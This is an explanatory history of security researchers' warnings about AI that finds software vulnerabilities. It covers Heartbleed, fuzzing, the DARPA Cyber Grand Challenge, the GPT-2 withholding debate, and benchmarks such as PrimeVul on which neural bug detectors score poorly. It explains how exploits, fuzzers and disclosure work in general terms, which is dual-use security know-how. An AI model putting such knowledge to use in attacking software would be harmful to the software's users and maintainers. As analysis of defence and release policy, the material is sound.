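# Security researchers' warnings about AI that finds software vulnerabilities, from GPT-2 to 2026

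## How software vulnerabilities are found, and why automating the search was a concern

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not permit. Criminals, spies and the people who defend against them have used automatic tools for decades to help find such flaws. Since before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some security specialists have warned that AI would take over much of the search, while many of their colleagues thought this was overhyped. By November 2026, AI systems had found, confirmed and repaired vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention, according to *SoK*, a 2026 survey by Lbath, Suri and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities. But the warnings were about more than finding bugs, and specialists had framed much of the debate before GPT-2 existed.

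### One memory error, from discovery to installation

Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, came from a simple mistake. To check that an encrypted connection is still open, one computer sends a short message along with its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL never checked the stated length against the message it received, so a server could reply with the contents of neighbouring memory, which sometimes included passwords or keys. According to DARPA (2016), the US military's research agency, the flaw was in the code for nearly two and a half years and exposed about half a million secure servers.

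For those two and a half years Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about. Discovery begins when a line of code looks wrong or a program behaves oddly. The researcher then needs proof, because the suspicious line may turn out to be harmless or unreachable. The most convincing proof is an exploit, an input or program that uses the vulnerability to produce a harmful effect. A specialist can develop one quickly. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a RAND study of 207 exploits, found that over 70% took a month or less to develop.

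An honest finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person responsible for the software, who must judge the report and write a patch. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder does this privately and allows a fixed time for a fix, commonly 90 days, before publishing. A published flaw usually gets a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue that numbers each disclosed vulnerability (Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160). Once published, the flaw is called an n-day. Anyone can learn about it, and it still threatens users who have not installed the fix.

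Installation is often the slowest stage. Lbath and colleagues cite research on large organisations in which a patch for desktop software could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. In another study they cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. Finding bugs faster shortens only the first stage, unless the same technology also speeds up judging the bugs, fixing them and installing the patches.

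### What people and tools each miss

A human reviewer can consider what a program is for and notice when it does something its designers never intended. Many important security flaws are of this type. Of the 207 exploits in Ablon's data, 67 used logic flaws, such as a way around a login check, while 110 corrupted memory and 41 relied on other mismanagement of memory (the categories overlap). But human review is slow, since large programs run to millions of lines, reviewers' attention flags, and few people are good at the work. In 2016 DARPA called the process "effectively artisanal".

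A fuzzing tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for failures. It needs no understanding of the code, it can run unattended, and when the program crashes, the tester has the input that caused it. But fuzzing can miss flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a logic error that lets a stranger log in. An over-read like Heartbleed's can also go unnoticed unless the tester adds a separate memory checker. Some code is also hard to reach by guessing. If a program enters the flawed branch only when a 32-bit number in the input has one exact value, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching it. Better fuzzers track which parts of the program each input reaches and build on the inputs that reach new code, which gets them past some of these barriers but not all.

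Static analysis searches source code for known bug patterns without running it. One such pattern is a memory copy whose length comes from outside the program. Static analysis can examine branches that no test input has reached, but it misses patterns that nobody has defined for it. It also produces many false positives, which are alarms about safe code, for example because the check that seems to be missing happens somewhere else. A tool's precision is the share of its reported bugs that are real.

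Fuzzers and static analysers could already find candidate bugs in bulk. Many of these were false positives, as Lbath and colleagues describe, so experts still had to sort the candidates, prove which were real and repair those. The interesting prospect for AI was therefore a machine that could do every step, from finding bugs to repairing them.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA paid for a contest between machines that search for software flaws years before language models could attempt the task. Its Cyber Grand Challenge had a budget of $55 million and drew more than 100 teams, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Legitimate Business Syndicate's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) reports that in the qualifying event of June 2015, 28 teams' systems had 24 hours to examine 131 programs and found flaws in more than 99 of them. Seven systems advanced to the final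 in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016.

| System | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University | First, 270,042 points, $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx, from the company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Second, 262,036 points, $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, led by students at the University of California, Santa Barbara | Third, 254,452 points, $750,000 |
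| Rubeus | Deep Red, engineers from the defence contractor Raytheon | Finalist |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu, from Berkeley, Syracuse and Lausanne | Finalist |
| Jima | CSDS, two people at the University of Idaho | Finalist |
| Crspy | disekt, from Athens, Georgia | Finalist |

The final was a game of capture the flag, in which each side defends its own programs while attacking everyone else's. Each system ran on its own isolated supercomputer, and its builders could not intervene. Over 96 rounds, the machines received unfamiliar programs, looked for vulnerabilities, proved them by attacking their opponents and patched their own copies. Each team earned points for successful attacks and for security, and its score was multiplied by a measure of how well its programs kept working. This prevented a team from winning the defensive half by replacing every program with one that did nothing.

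Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, reported that the winner, Mayhem, crashed more than halfway through the contest. It nearly lost as a result, but it had led for most of the day and still won. The whole field finished within 11% of the top score. Mike Walker, the DARPA manager in charge, was impressed by the discovery of a single bug. The organisers had planted a version of a notorious flaw in the mail program Sendmail, which was so hard for tools to detect that researchers had written papers asking why automatic analysis could not find it. One of the machines found it and proved it. The systems also found vulnerabilities that the contest's designers had not planted.

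Mayhem then played against people at the annual capture-the-flag contest of the hacker conference DEF CON. Walker had told DARPA's press office beforehand that "Any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking." Mayhem finished last of fifteen teams, with 72,047 points to the winning team PPP's 113,555, according to the final scores from Legitimate Business Syndicate (2016), the group that ran the game. Last place makes the result sound worse than it was, because these were among the best teams in the world and the fourteenth-placed humans scored 73,368, less than 2% more than Mayhem. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist and writer, guessed after the match that machines would routinely beat people in about a decade. In *Robot Hacking Games*, Schneier (2022) noted that Mayhem had not come last in every category all of the time. He no longer knew whether his prediction was on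 track, since DARPA had not repeated the event, although China had held at least seven of its own. DARPA later ran a different contest, built around AI.

None of this involved a language model, and Schneier wrote that no team in 2016 used modern machine learning. Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a method that turns the conditions along a path through a program into equations and solves them. TechSpot's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch cybersecurity* quotes an example from David Brumley, the Carnegie Mellon professor who led ForAllSecure, in which the machine solves "x + 5 = 7" for x where a fuzzer would keep guessing. Symbolic execution can therefore get past the 32-bit barrier described above. But paths multiply with every branch and loop, and a large program has more of them than any computer can work through.

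Most of the systems in the later disputes are instead agents, in which a language model, trained on large amounts of text and code, plans and acts over many steps using tools such as a debugger or a code browser. The software around the model, called the harness, provides those tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Unlike a fuzzer, an agent can read a comment or a manual and infer what the code should do, but it can also produce fluent explanations that are wrong. Mayhem's record is evidence that machines could automate the whole sequence on small, purpose-built targets, but it is weak evidence of how fast language models would learn to do so on real ones.

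### Four claims that people run together

On the day of the final, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published one of the clearer early warnings. It argued that finding and patching vulnerabilities automatically might help defenders, who have to find every hole while an attacker needs only one. But a tool that also wrote and launched exploits could power a new version of the Morris worm, which spread across the internet in 1988, that found new zero-day vulnerabilities as it spread. The group warned that many household devices could not be patched in time, or ever. Even an obscure brand of thermostat, which no skilled attacker would spend weeks on, would become worth attacking once the work took almost no effort.

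EFF asked for precautions and opposed any ban. It thought no extra precautions were needed yet, because DARPA had run the contest on its own simplified operating system and the tools would need heavy modification to work on ordinary software. Three days later, Fortune's headline was *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation* (Morris, 2016). The headline left out these distinctions, as does much of the later argument, so it helps to separate four claims.

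1. AI will find vulnerabilities in real software.
2. People without the relevant skill will be able to use it to do so.
3. Attacks will rise.
4. Repair will fall behind.

Each of these claims can be true while the next is false. The Cyber Grand Challenge gave early support to the first claim but not the second, because the entrants, some of them teams of more than 20, had prepared for two years, and each machine needed a supercomputer. With language models, whether the second claim holds when the first does depends largely on access. A restricted model, which its developer offers only to vetted users, may find many bugs without giving novices that ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it outside the developer's control.

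Even if novices can find zero-days, attacks need not increase, because attackers may already have had plenty of ways in. *Software security, disclosure, and bug bounties*, a post on the security mailing list Dailydave, was a reply to a claim that zero-day attacks were taking a growing share of the total. It estimated that the industry caught about 30 zero-day exploits in use each year, excluding web applications. The writer called this "a drop in the bucket" compared with all the computers compromised when people open malicious attachments, even if the figure had doubled in five years. Both could be right, since a share can grow and still be very small. The best counterargument is EFF's thermostat example, in which cheap exploits may lead to attacks on targets that nobody bothered with before.

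A rise in attacks also doesn't mean that repair is getting slower. Attackers might turn to n-days on machines whose owners never update, while maintainers respond to new reports as promptly as ever. Repair can also fall behind without a rise in attacks, and without AI. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, receive automatic bug reports from a fuzzing system called syzbot. Lbath and colleagues found that they fixed 26% of 8,387 reports from 2019 to 2023 within 90 days. Projects that had integrated Google's OSS-Fuzz service into their own workflow fixed 71% of 23,907 bugs within 90 days. The two programmes differ in their targets and in the severity of the bugs they find, so the way reports arrive cannot fully explain the gap. Still, automated tools could find bugs faster than developers fixed them well before language models were used in the search.

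### Are vulnerabilities sparse or plentiful?

Whether more searching makes anyone safer depends on how many bugs there are to find. Schneier (2014), in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, raised this in the debate over whether the US National Security Agency should report the vulnerabilities it found or keep them as weapons. If vulnerabilities are sparse, each repair removes one that an enemy might have used. If they are plentiful, the enemy has probably found different ones, so repairing those the agency found does little to reduce the enemy's collection.

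Schneier thought software vulnerabilities were plentiful, but that some were much easier to find than others, so two people searching separately would often find the same one. Heartbleed, for example, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers independently found it within two days of each other. Schneier therefore wanted the government to lean towards disclosing the vulnerabilities it knew about, even though they were plentiful.

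Dan Geer took up the question that August in *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik* (Geer, 2014), a keynote at the Black Hat security conference. Geer was security chief at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the CIA and other US intelligence agencies. He reprinted the relevant passage in a mailing-list thread titled *I am the reason we cannot have nice things on the Internet* (Geer, 2014). Removing one bug from six is a real improvement, he argued, but "Six-thousand-take-away-one has no detectable value." He believed that vulnerabilities were scarce enough for the US government to buy them all, at ten times any competing bid, and publish them. He based this partly on automation, reasoning that a seller who refused to deal with the Americans would know that someone else's tools could soon find the same bug, making it worthless.

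A little arithmetic makes the disagreement concrete. Suppose a program holds N findable bugs, an attacker knows a of them, and defenders find and fix d, chosen at random. Any one of the attacker's bugs has a chance d/N of being among those fixed, so the number that the attacker can expect to keep is

a(1 − d/N).

Suppose an attacker knows of 10 bugs in a program, and defenders fix 40 of the program's bugs at random. If the program has 50 bugs, the attacker keeps 2 on average. If it has 5,000, the attacker keeps an average of 9.92, so the defenders' work makes almost no difference. Even with only 50 bugs, the attacker may need just one, and the chance that the defenders fix all 10 is about 8%.

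Automation would help both attackers and defenders find more bugs, but when bugs are plentiful, equal help favors the attacker. If there are 5,000 bugs, and an attacker knows 100 while defenders fix 400, the attacker would still have 92 left, compared with fewer than ten before automation.

The formula assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find, that the two sides search independently, that every fix works and reaches every user at once, and that nobody adds new bugs. It also treats N as fixed, though a better tool increases N by finding bugs that were previously too well hidden. The independence assumption matters most for AI. A reader commenting on Schneier (2015), *How Many Vulnerabilities Are there in Software?*, a post about Geer's later proposals for counting bugs, pointed out that if attackers and defenders find exactly the same bugs, patching works even where bugs are dense.

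If defenders and an attacker run the same model over the same code, the defenders may find nearly all the bugs the attacker finds. If the defenders' 40 bugs include all ten of the attacker's, fixing them leaves the attacker with none, whether the program has 50 bugs or 5,000. If they include nine of the ten, the attacker has one left. A shared model could therefore make patching effective even when bugs are plentiful, provided that the defenders search first and users install the fixes. Until then, the overlap puts defenders at a disadvantage, because the attacker will probably soon find the bugs they have just found but not yet fixed.

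The best-known estimate of how often two searchers found the same bug before AI comes from the RAND study. A private research group, called BUSBY in the study, let RAND's analysts see 14 years of its exploits, from 2002 to 2016. Ablon and her co-author Andy Bogart divided the period into intervals and measured the share of BUSBY's vulnerabilities that other people had found and made public by the end of each one. The median was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. Zero-days in the collection remained publicly unknown for an average of 6.9 years.

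These figures do not settle Schneier's question, and Ablon did not claim they did. A low rate of rediscovery could mean that bugs are dense, or only that they are hard to find. RAND's press release, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), attributed the price of a zero-day exploit mainly to its inherent value and a lack of supply, with labour a minor part, so buyers, at least, were not acting as though good exploits were common. The data also come from one group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objected that the study measured how often a secret bug became public, while critics of stockpiling worry about how often a rival agency finds the same bug and keeps it secret.

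The 90-day figure matters most for what came later, because a private report and a three-month wait are reasonable when the chance that someone else will publish the same bug in the meantime is below 1%. Lbath and colleagues describe coordinated disclosure as depending on that scarcity of discovery. They also cite a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the web language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. One case cannot replace RAND's rate, and nobody has yet repeated the study for a period in which many searchers use similar models. Older evidence is divided on whether finding bugs uses them up: one study found no clear depletion in mature software, and another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. Recent forecasts that AI will exhaust the supply assume that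 bugs are sparse enough to run out.

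## 2018 to 2019, the Malicious Use report and the GPT-2 release

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors, surveyed ways people might use AI to do harm. It was published in February 2018, eighteen months after the Cyber Grand Challenge, and considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It covered drone attacks, propaganda and state surveillance as well as hacking, and gave little space to bug finding. A year later OpenAI withheld a language model for fear of misuse. Three of the report's authors had worked at OpenAI, and its lead author had since moved there. Both the company and its critics argued in terms borrowed from software security, although the feared misuse had nothing to do with software flaws.

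### Bug finding in the 2018 report

Most of the authors came from universities, policy institutes and AI research, although Insurance Journal's *Experts Warn on Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called them "26 security experts". Only two, Bobby Filar and Hyrum Anderson, worked at a security company, Endgame, which sold software for detecting attacks. Filar said in The CyberWire's *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a podcast interview, that he and Anderson had joined the report to contribute the cybersecurity part. Another author, Peter Eckersley, worked at EFF, which had warned about DARPA's contest.

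Brundage and colleagues argued in a single sentence that AI bug finding would help attackers because it could relieve their shortage of labour. Defenders were short of people too. The report cited a survey in which 82% of decision-makers at organisations in eight countries reported a lack of security skills. The report also gave vulnerability finders as an example of dual-use technology, which can serve both attackers and defenders.

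The Malicious Use report illustrated the danger with a short piece of fiction. In it, neural networks make fuzzers better at recognising promising states of a program, and large companies and parts of some Western governments use the improved fuzzers to secure their own systems. After a year or two, organised criminals in eastern Europe adopt the method and release WannaLaugh, ransomware that keeps receiving new exploits. Fully patched computers mostly resist it, but older phones, laptops and household devices don't, and tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. The attack succeeds even though defenders had the improved fuzzers first, because so many devices lack the fixes. The criminals are professionals, so the story doesn't depend on unskilled people learning to find bugs.

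The Malicious Use report gave far more space to phishing, which means tricking people with messages that look trustworthy, than to bug finding. Phishing was its main example of how AI would expand existing threats. A spear-phishing message, written for one particular victim, works better than a mass mailing but takes hours of research. AI could let attackers send tailored messages in large numbers. The report could cite an experiment in which two researchers at the security company ZeroFox built a system that wrote tweets to match each target's interests and added a link. Filar recalled that it raised the success rate from 5–10% to 60–70% in a trial on the researchers' friends. For bug finding, the report could cite products that predicted which code might be flawed, and the winner of DARPA's contest, which had done badly against people. The difference in coverage probably reflected the evidence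 available in 2018.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence proposed several countermeasures relevant to bug finding. It called for software companies to use AI to find their own vulnerabilities before adversaries did. It also raised the possibility of assessing the risks of some research before publication, sharing some offensive tools only among trusted organisations, and offering AI through a central service so that customers could use a model without receiving a copy. According to the report, such limits were unlikely to stop everyone, since well-resourced attackers could steal the code, but a combination of measures could reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

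Security companies were mostly unalarmed. SecurityWeek's *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* quoted Andy Patel, an adviser at the Finnish company F-Secure, on the fear that machine-learning fuzzers would find "countless zero-day vulnerabilities". Patel said defenders would have the same fuzzers, so "things will probably look the same as they do now". Steve Grobman, chief technology officer at McAfee, thought studying how criminals might use AI was better than trying to limit research. Thomas Dullien, a Google researcher, doubted that anyone could tell in advance which research would be dual-use.

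Patel's argument works only if attackers and defenders benefit equally from equal tools. They may not if bugs are plentiful, or if defenders can find and fix a bug but can't get the fix onto people's devices, as in the WannaLaugh story. But the evidence on attacks at the time supported the sceptics. Filar himself said that there were no known cases of attackers using AI, because simpler methods still worked, and that the report's authors were split on how worried to be.

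### GPT-2 and what OpenAI feared

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, could do poorly on highly technical ones, and sometimes described fires burning under water.

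OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only a much smaller version, with 124 million parameters. It listed four possible misuses of such systems: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. None of them involved finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI acknowledged that there might be uses it could not yet anticipate, but the danger it described was text that deceives or abuses people. This is easy to overlook when comparing GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model at the centre of a 2026 dispute over bug finding.

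*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's later account of the GPT-2 release, listed code autocompletion among the model's beneficial uses. Its example was Deep TabNine, which a former OpenAI intern had developed and trained on about two million files from GitHub. The paper's assessment of misuse concentrated on disinformation, spam and phishing.

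### Three replies

OpenAI described its decision as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the older name for coordinated disclosure. Endgame's researchers responded about a week later in *Why we release our security research*, a post now published by Elastic, which Endgame has since joined. They faced awkward questions themselves, because they had co-written the 2018 report and had also released tools that criminals could use. One tool learned by trial and error how to alter malicious programs to get them past machine-learning antivirus software.

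Endgame's defence was that its releases had not openly targeted flaws in any software product, that attackers had cheaper ways to avoid detection, and that it had published defences along with the attacks. The researchers offered four principles for releasing such work:

- invite debate from people with no stake in the release;
- follow established disclosure practice, with early notice to those affected and generous time before publication;
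- expect public criticism;
- give authors the benefit of the doubt, whether they release or withhold.

They leaned towards caution on GPT-2. They accepted that other scientists had a legitimate interest in checking OpenAI's results, and that governments could build their own copy. But they thought "we should probably not let every script kiddie on the internet have access" (a script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools). They proposed that authors who feared their own model was dangerous should submit it for review. If the reviewers agreed, a report would be published with advice on reducing the harm.

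EFF was much more critical. It objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model, though it took no position on whether the company should have. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists while refusing it to academics, and had published a list of risks without detailed analysis. Outsiders therefore could not check how dangerous the model was, and headlines about a robot apocalypse followed. EFF wanted OpenAI to at least give academic researchers full access. It also wanted people to stop invoking responsible disclosure, a process meant to end in publication, to justify withholding research with no release date.

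Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, partly defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, compared a sudden release to publishing a software flaw without warning anyone. He thought withholding the model would probably give people at least a couple of months to prepare, an estimate he based on the cost of training a copy. OpenAI had trained the previous model on 8 graphics processors for a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so a copy might need 80 processors for a month. At cloud prices, that would cost about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error.

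That price was also Howard's main argument for release, because a foreign government that wanted to influence an election could easily pay it, while many of the people who might build defences could not. When asked whether OpenAI should publish, he wrote, "Frankly, I don't know."

Howard and Endgame agreed that states could copy GPT-2 but differed over which attackers mattered most. Withholding a model mostly handicaps defenders if the main danger comes from governments, but even a temporary barrier has some value if the danger comes from large numbers of unskilled people. The same disagreement recurs whenever a laboratory restricts a model that finds bugs.

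### Does the comparison with coordinated disclosure hold?

Coordinated disclosure starts with a private report to the software's maintainer, but EFF pointed out that fake news has no "vendor" to tell. OpenAI did give four universities and institutes early access to larger versions of GPT-2, and it spoke to companies that disinformation campaigns might target. These groups could study the problem, and a social network could remove some of the fakes, but none of them could fix the weakness that made the fakes work.

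Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, noted that programmers can often fix a software flaw completely within weeks and send the fix out automatically, but that misuse of AI more often exploits ordinary social habits. They gave the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody would want to remove. Endgame's researchers had similarly said that there would always be "unpatched" people who were new to the internet.

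The closest equivalent to a patch for GPT-2 was software that detected its output. By November 2019 OpenAI had a detector that was right about 95% of the time, which it considered too inaccurate to use alone. If GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of a website's million posts, and the detector was equally accurate on human and machine text, it would catch 9,500 of GPT-2's posts but also flag 49,500 written by people. Only 16% of the flagged posts would be GPT-2's. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, which would raise that share to 91%. Publishing the detector would also help people evade it.

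In software, the waiting period before a flaw is published has a limit, and RAND's data had suggested that others rarely rediscover a flaw during such a wait. OpenAI set no release date for the full GPT-2 model in February 2019, promising only to discuss its strategy again in six months. EFF argued that no finite delay would reduce the danger, since powerful institutions would reproduce the work in the meantime. In August, OpenAI said that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The delay allowed time for study and public warning, but other groups were catching up throughout.

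The comparison therefore fails at each step, but that doesn't mean OpenAI should have published. The Oxford researchers Shevlane and Dafoe, the latter a co-author of the 2018 report, observed that advocates of openness were also borrowing arguments from software security. Grover's developers, for example, whose similar model generated fake news, argued that attackers would build their own anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because they can patch it. Shevlane and Dafoe reasoned that publication helps defenders less when there is no patch, and they tentatively concluded that it would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases.

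The comparison fits better for a model that finds software vulnerabilities. Its developer can report the bugs to maintainers and delay release while they patch them. But the patches cover only the bugs found so far, and the model can still find more.

### The staged release and its effect on later warnings

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with a model of 355 million parameters in May, one of 774 million in August and the full model in November. The full model was only slightly more dangerous by OpenAI's own measure, the credibility of its text. People surveyed by researchers at Cornell rated its credibility 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version.

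OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Solaiman and colleagues had watched forums where people organised disinformation and abuse. They found discussion of misusing GPT-2, such as for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone was writing the code to do it. They attributed the talk to the publicity around the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for several ideologies.

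This was reasonable evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about governments or skilled criminals, who rarely plan in public, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged. It also could not show whether the delay had prevented any harm, because the full model was not yet public. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, added about six months to the record. It reported no successful misuse by low- or mid-skilled groups, and threat analysts had seen no discernible change in the operations of state-backed groups. The paper warned that "significant improvements in reliability could change this".

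The GPT-2 release changed some researchers' behaviour. Connor Leahy replicated the model and planned to publish the result, but decided against it after talking to OpenAI and others. Two master's students at Brown University did publish their replication, partly to show how easily an attacker could do the same. The release also gave people a reason to distrust AI laboratories. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, recorded accusations that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to get attention, and suggestions that it rename itself "ClosedAI". A writer at CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, later described a split between machine-learning researchers, many of whom saw deliberate hype, and policy specialists, who mostly welcomed the precedent even though this model was "not especially risky".

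Crootof, a law professor who also co-wrote the 2018 report, used the term "the pretext problem" to describe how a company can overstate a danger to justify secrecy that serves its own interests. She wanted laboratories to disclose what a withheld system could do and why they were withholding it, so that outsiders could judge. OpenAI had admitted in February that it was not sure its decision was right, but people remembered a company calling its product too dangerous to release and then releasing it nine months later without visible harm. That was a fair reason to ask for better evidence the next time. OpenAI had not predicted that AI would learn to find vulnerabilities, however, so the episode was not evidence about whether it would.

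## 2020 to 2022, when most specialists expected slow change

In 2020, "AI that finds vulnerabilities" usually meant small neural networks that researchers had trained for that one job, and rarely meant language models like GPT-2. The networks had reported accuracy as high as 95% but mostly failed on real software. Policy researchers at CSET looked at the wider uses of machine learning in hacking and expected slow change. OpenAI tested a code-writing model as a bug finder in 2021, and the result gave no reason to expect faster change.

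### How a neural bug detector worked

Static analysis depends on experts who write down each bug pattern in advance. *VulDeePecker* (2018) described itself as the first vulnerability detector based on deep learning (neural networks with many layers). It aimed to spare experts this tedious work and to miss fewer flaws. The idea caught on quickly. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020), Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues counted 92 papers that used learning methods to find bugs, published in leading security and software venues in 2019 and 2020.

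Most of the detectors worked in roughly the same way. Researchers collected thousands of functions (a function is a named piece of a program that does one job) and labelled each one vulnerable or safe. The network converted a function into a list of numbers, and from those it calculated a probability that the function was vulnerable. Training adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In other words, it looked for the θ that maximises the product

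∏ p(y | x, θ)

over all the functions x and their labels y. In practice, each function adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives a vulnerable function a 90% chance of being vulnerable, the penalty is 0.11, and if it gives 10%, the penalty is 2.30. After training, the network could classify functions it had never seen.

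The designs differed mainly in how they represented code. VulDeePecker treated it as a sequence of words and symbols. It kept only the lines connected to a potentially risky operation, such as certain calls to other functions. Because programmers can choose from endless names, it replaced most of their own with labels like VAR1 and FUNC1. Another detector, Devign, represented each function as a graph, with links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it. These links help because the lines that together cause a memory error may be far apart.

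### High scores that did not carry over

Chakraborty's team at Columbia University tested four of these detectors on code from the web browser Chromium and from Debian, a version of Linux. The four were VulDeePecker, the similar SySeVR, Devign, and a detector by Russell and colleagues. The test data contained 18,169 functions, about 9% of them labelled vulnerable. The team tested each detector as originally trained, then again after retraining it on part of the new data.

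The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real vulnerabilities that a detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector | F1 its developers reported | F1 on Chromium and Debian code | F1 after retraining on that code |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 85.4% | 12.2% | 15.7% |
| SySeVR | 85.2% | 10.4% | 30.3% |
| Russell and colleagues, trained on artificial examples | 84.0% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
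| Devign, as rebuilt by Chakraborty's team | 73.3% | 16.7% | 29.9% |

VulDeePecker's precision fell from 86.9% to 11.1%, so about eight of every nine alarms were false. Flagging functions at random would have given a precision of about 9%.

Duplicates explained part of the gap. Many of VulDeePecker's original examples were artificial or simplified code that illustrated a known type of flaw. After the system cut them down to a few lines and replaced the names, many became identical. Chakraborty and colleagues found that 67% of the samples were duplicates. A network can get the answer right by memorization if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test. In the Chromium and Debian code, fewer than 1% of the functions were duplicates before this processing.

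The detectors also relied on irrelevant details. In one function that a detector correctly flagged, the words that most influenced its answer were in the opening lines, while the flaw was in printing commands further down. Chakraborty's team built its own detector, ReVeal, to avoid these problems. It beat the others on the same data, with a precision of 30.9% and a recall of 60.9%, but nearly seven in ten of its alarms were still false.

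### Wrong labels and missing context

The new test data had a weakness too. To save effort, researchers usually looked for a change that fixed a vulnerability and labelled every function it touched as previously vulnerable, and Chakraborty's team did the same. But programmers often tidy up neighbouring code while fixing a bug, so some of the functions labelled vulnerable had nothing wrong with them. If a detector correctly classified one of these as safe, its answer would be scored as wrong.

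Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), two of whom, including Ding, had worked on the earlier study, measured how common this was in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. They randomly sampled 50 functions labelled vulnerable from each of several datasets and had three people examine them. In the data collected by Devign's developers, which Chakraborty's team had considered the most realistic available, only 24% of the sampled functions were vulnerable. An earlier check of BigVul, another popular dataset, had found 25%. Ding's team also found that up to 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions in some datasets were exact copies of training examples.

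The researchers then built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul, with 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. They removed duplicates and labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the only one changed by a security fix, or if the public description of the flaw pointed to it. They also sorted the code by date, so that a model was trained on older code and tested on newer code. This prevented a model from being trained on the repaired version of a function and then tested on the original, flawed version.

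Scores fell sharply again on PrimeVul, a test with far more accurate labels than the older ones. StarCoder2, an open-weight code model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 score of 68.3% when its training and test data both came from BigVul. The same trained model scored 3.1% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead raised that only to 18.1%. Wrong labels in the older tests therefore cannot explain away the poor results.

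Accuracy, the measure behind the 95% claims, did not reveal this failure. StarCoder2 classified 97% of PrimeVul's test functions correctly, but only 695 of the 25,911 were vulnerable, so a program that called every function safe would have scored slightly higher. Ding and colleagues proposed a more practical measure, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when it may raise false alarms on at most 0.5% of safe functions. StarCoder2 missed 90% under that limit, even after training on PrimeVul, which means it found about 72 vulnerabilities in the test set while raising up to 126 false alarms.

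In their hardest test, each vulnerable function was paired with its repaired version, which might differ by a single added check. Random guessing labels both versions correctly in about a quarter of such pairs. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did so in 13% when told to reason step by step, and the researchers concluded that it could not outperform guessing. That conclusion slightly understates GPT-4's ability. It usually gave both versions the same label, so one label had to be wrong. In the 21% of pairs where it gave them different labels, it was right about 61% of the time, so it had some ability to tell them apart, though not enough to be useful.

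Human experts might also struggle with this test. Whether a function is safe often depends on whether another part of the program has already checked its input, and a detector given only one function lacks that information. Ding's team admitted that the standard test "may be asking an impossible question". They recommended giving models more of the surrounding program, combining them with conventional analysis tools, and breaking the problem into steps.

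The poor scores were therefore a good reason not to rely on the detectors of the time, but they were much weaker evidence about a system that could explore a whole program and test suspected flaws. As late as 2026, *SecCodePRM* reported that off-the-shelf models, including OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B, still struggled to identify vulnerable code without the full program, while AI agents were already finding unknown flaws in real software.

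### CSET's two reports on hype

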